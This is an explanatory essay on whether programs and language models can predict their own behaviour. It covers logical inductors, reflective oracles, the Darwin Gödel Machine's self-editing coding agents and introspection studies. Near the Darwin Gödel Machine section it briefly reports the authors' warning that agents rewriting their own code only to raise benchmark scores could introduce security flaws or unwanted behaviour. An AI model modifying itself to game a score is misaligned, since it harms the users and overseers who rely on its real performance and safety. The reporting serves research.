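If M answers within 60 seconds, `late` returns the opposite, so M is wrong. M can be right only by answering 0 after that, when `late` is already returning 0. Therefore, no predictor can both be right about every program and always answer before the program finishes. *A Turing test for free will* (2013) applies this kind of reasoning to decisions and concludes that "it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself."

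The limit applies to methods that must work for all programs, so shortcuts like the formula for the loop function `f` are still possible. A predictor may also decline to answer, as in Sultan and colleagues' termination test.

### Probabilities that nobody can exploit

Since no predictor can be right about every program, a more modest goal is to assign probabilities without systematic errors that someone could profit from. Garrabrant and colleagues define this goal with an imaginary market. Each claim, such as "`f(1000)` is divisible by 3", has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The predictor's probability for the claim is the price at which it must buy and sell shares. Every day, a separate process publishes more proved facts, such as the results of finished computations, and the predictor sets new prices.

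The traders in this market are programs whose running time grows at most polynomially with the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it.

For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day and make 50 cents on each. Traders can also profit without knowing which claims are true. If a reasoner prices two mutually exclusive outputs of a program at 70 and 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.30 and pay out at most $1.

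Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion by simulating a growing collection of traders and searching each day for prices at which their combined trades could earn at most a tiny amount. They call any reasoner that meets the criterion a logical inductor and derive many properties from the criterion alone.

Some results about logical inductors concern halting. Suppose a fast procedure generates an endless list of programs that all eventually stop. A logical inductor's probability on day n that the nth program stops approaches 1, even if the programs take far longer than n days to run. If the programs all provably run forever, the probability approaches 0. If a program runs forever but the inductor's axioms can't prove it, the inductor never becomes certain that it does. However, its probability that such programs stop within any number of steps that a formula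 or program can specify still approaches 0.

Suppose that each day a logical inductor prices a new claim about its own prices, "today's price of this claim is below 80 cents". If the price always stayed just below 80 cents, every claim would be true, and traders would keep profiting by buying shares that pay $1. If the price always stayed at or above 80 cents, every claim would be false, and traders would profit by selling. The inductor's prices instead approach 80 cents so closely that no trader can tell which side the next one will fall on. For a series of programs like D, with a threshold of one half, the probability approaches 50%.

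This works because the criterion requires each trader's purchases to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must therefore do neither at some price in between. Without this requirement, a trader could buy below 80 cents and sell at 80 cents or above, so it would trade at every price.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Its current probability for a claim approaches the probability it expects, on average, to assign later. If it assumes that it will later consider a claim more than 95% likely, then under that assumption it already considers the claim at least about 95% likely. The precise version of this result makes an exception for paradoxical claims, which the later belief may itself make false.

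All these guarantees are asymptotic, which means they describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. The criterion rules out only unlimited profit, so a logical inductor's prices could be terrible for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every provable claim, a date by which the inductor will be confident of it. They write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and compare them to idealized theories of prediction that have inspired practical methods.

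One of the calibration results covers a situation similar to a coding agent's. If the reasoner learns the answers to earlier questions before predicting the next one, the average difference between its probabilities and the truth approaches zero. An agent that runs each program after predicting its output gets this kind of feedback, but it would have to learn from the feedback to benefit.

### Oracles that randomize

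*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) instead uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't necessarily answer by computation. This oracle answers whether a given program returns 1 with a probability above p, even if that program uses the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

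Their version of the paradox is a program L that puts this question to the oracle about itself, with p = 0.5, and returns 1 if the answer is no and 0 if it is yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, L returns 1 with probability 1 − x, which leaves three possibilities:

- If 1 − x is above 0.5, the oracle must always answer yes. Then x = 1 and L never returns 1, a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is below 0.5, the oracle must always answer no. Then x = 0 and L always returns 1, also a contradiction.
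- If x = 0.5, L returns 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that, for a similar program, every reflective oracle has to answer such a question yes half the time. The contradiction disappears because the oracle never outputs the exact probability. D could contradict M's forecast because M output a definite number that D could compare with 0.5.

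An oracle for the halting problem could predict ordinary programs, but not programs that use the halting oracle themselves. Reflective oracles can also handle two players who predict each other. In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose different sides. If both players use the same reflective oracle, each chooses heads half the time, which is the game's standard solution.

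No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answers. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that approach the right answers over time, though the definition doesn't require any way to tell how close the current guess is. Kusum also proves that one ideal predictor built on such an oracle has a calibration property on every sequence of bits, including sequences that no program could generate.

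### What is known about trained networks

Few of these properties are guaranteed in a trained network. Its probabilities for different complete answers to one prompt can't sum to more than 1, so no trader could profit by selling bets on all of them. Researchers have found that base models tend to be calibrated, but this isn't guaranteed for every program.

No published result appears to show that a trained network meets the logical induction criterion. The criterion covers endless lists of ever longer claims, while a network has a limited context and, after training, fixed weights. A fixed network that keeps making a recognizable mistake would fail the criterion, because a trader could keep betting against it. One such mistake would be reading a plus sign as addition after the program has redefined it. Damani and colleagues' model sometimes stated probabilities for contradictory answers that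 summed to more than 1, and a trader could profit steadily from that too.

Trust in later beliefs is easier to test. A tester could compare the probability that the model gives each answer immediately, without writing a trace, with the share of its written traces that end in that answer, and check whether the two differ systematically across many programs.

Sampling makes a network's answers random, but not in the way a reflective oracle requires. If M answered 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half, D would output 1 half the time and both forecasts would be nearly right. Ordinary sampling has no mechanism for finding this balance. A model that answers 0.3 in 90% of samples and 0.6 in the rest makes D output 1 in 90% of runs, well above both forecasts.

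### Changing code by proof or by experiment

A system that edits its own code has to decide whether each change is an improvement. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a theoretical program that rewrites part of itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The proof starts from axioms that describe the program's hardware, initial code and goal. It must also show that continuing to search for a better rewrite would not be more useful.

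A program that changes itself only after proving the change useful never acts on a mistaken forecast, provided its axioms are correct, but it misses useful changes that it can't prove. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to AI systems. Their example is a coding agent that is given an extra tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps or confuses the agent depends on how the language model responds to it, which the scaffold's code doesn't show.

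Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, tests changes by experiment instead. It began with one coding agent that could run shell commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive. That agent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system tested the new version on 10 coding tasks, and on up to 200 if it did well. It archived every version that could still edit code, including those that scored worse than their parents.

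The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by the best agent rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to make several attempts at a task and choose among them. The system changed only the scaffold, not the language model or the program that chose parents and managed the archive.

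Zhang and colleagues also ran other language models in the original scaffold and in the best scaffold from the SWE-bench run. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench tasks solved.

| Language model | Original scaffold | Best scaffold found | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |

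The same edits helped four times as much with one model as with another. Even someone who could predict every line of the scaffold would not know how much the edits would help, because that depends on the model's replies.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so a good predictor could save a lot of time by rejecting bad changes early. It could also reject valuable ones. In rounds 4 and 56, the new agent scored lower than its parent, but the same line later produced an agent that beat all its predecessors. A predictor that correctly rejected every change that lowered the score would have ended that line before it produced the better agent.

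Later systems keep the experimental approach. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on an agent's descendants instead of the agent's own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that makes the changes.

Benchmark experiments measure only some of what matters. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made only to raise a score could introduce security flaws or unwanted behavior, and that repeated rounds of changes could amplify these problems. They ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and reported no harmful behavior.

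### Can a model predict its own replies?

Traces leave out how a model arrives at its replies, but a model might still be able to predict some of its own behavior. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving models a prompt and having them predict, without written reasoning, a property of the answer they would give, such as its second letter or whether it would be an even number. Predicting a property is a better test than predicting the whole answer, because a model could get the whole answer right just by responding to the prompt as usual.

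Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The group then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behavior. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Training on more examples didn't close the gap.

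Binder and colleagues also measured a form of calibration. A calibrated model that names a cat in 60% of samples, a bear in 30% and a bat in 10% should assign a 70% probability to "a" as the second letter of its answer. On a task of this kind, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after training on its own behavior, but only to 21.3 after cross-prediction training. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, not the probabilities of the alternatives. Llama improved less on other properties.

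Another experiment is relevant to systems that change themselves. The group changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it again, this time on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behavior in 35.4% of cases and its old behavior in 21.7%, although the new training included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions had partly adjusted to the change, but most were still wrong.

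The researchers suggest that a model computes its likely answer internally and then works out the property before it writes anything. This resembles a neural debugger's jump over a function call, and it has a similar limit. The models failed to predict the length of their responses, the main character of a story they would write, or the sentiment of a movie review they would write. An answer of hundreds of tokens takes hundreds of passes through the network, and a model can't fit that much computation in before it writes its first token.

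Ezra and colleagues tested how well 15 models, without special training, could predict which words they would associate with a given word, whether they would refuse a request, and which of four questions they would find hardest. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best average accuracy, at 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50%, which Ezra and colleagues describe as the level of random guessing.

That baseline is too low for the word test, where the best score was 63%. Most of the words offered did not appear in the models' lists, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored above 50%, and possibly above 63%. The benchmark also marked answers in an invalid format as wrong, which may partly explain some low scores. The results still suggest that general ability doesn't guarantee self-knowledge, since the small model Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58%, more than Gemini.

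### Privileged access or resemblance

Researchers disagree about what explains the advantage in self-prediction. The optimistic view, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the privileged access hypothesis, is that with suitable prompting or training, a model can use information about its internal computation that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behavior. A rival explanation is that models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that found no additional advantage in self-prediction after accounting for similarity. The paper concludes that models do model themselves better than others, but that these experiments don't show awareness of their own processing.

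Some of a model's apparent self-knowledge can come from clues in the text. For example, a model can sometimes name the sampling temperature at which it wrote a sentence, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that another model does equally well when it sees the same prompt and sentence.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes stronger evidence from an experiment that trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes. When the models later reported those weights in a separate conversation, their reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices, compared with near zero for untrained models' guesses. However, the training may only have stored facts about the models' preferences, in which case the reports don't show that a model can observe a decision as it makes it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence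 for privileged access as mixed.

Similarity may be enough for predicting a scaffold, since a useful forecast doesn't require introspection. But even the trained models got about half of these short questions wrong, while calling the model gives a real reply. An agent that wants to check a change to its scaffold can therefore sample several real replies and predict only what the surrounding Python code would do with each, without running any commands in them. If seven of ten replies to a task lead the small scaffold above to return "finished", the estimated probability of that result is 70%. On a longer task, each new prompt depends on what the previous command did, so the agent would also have to predict each command's result, and any mistake would affect later replies.
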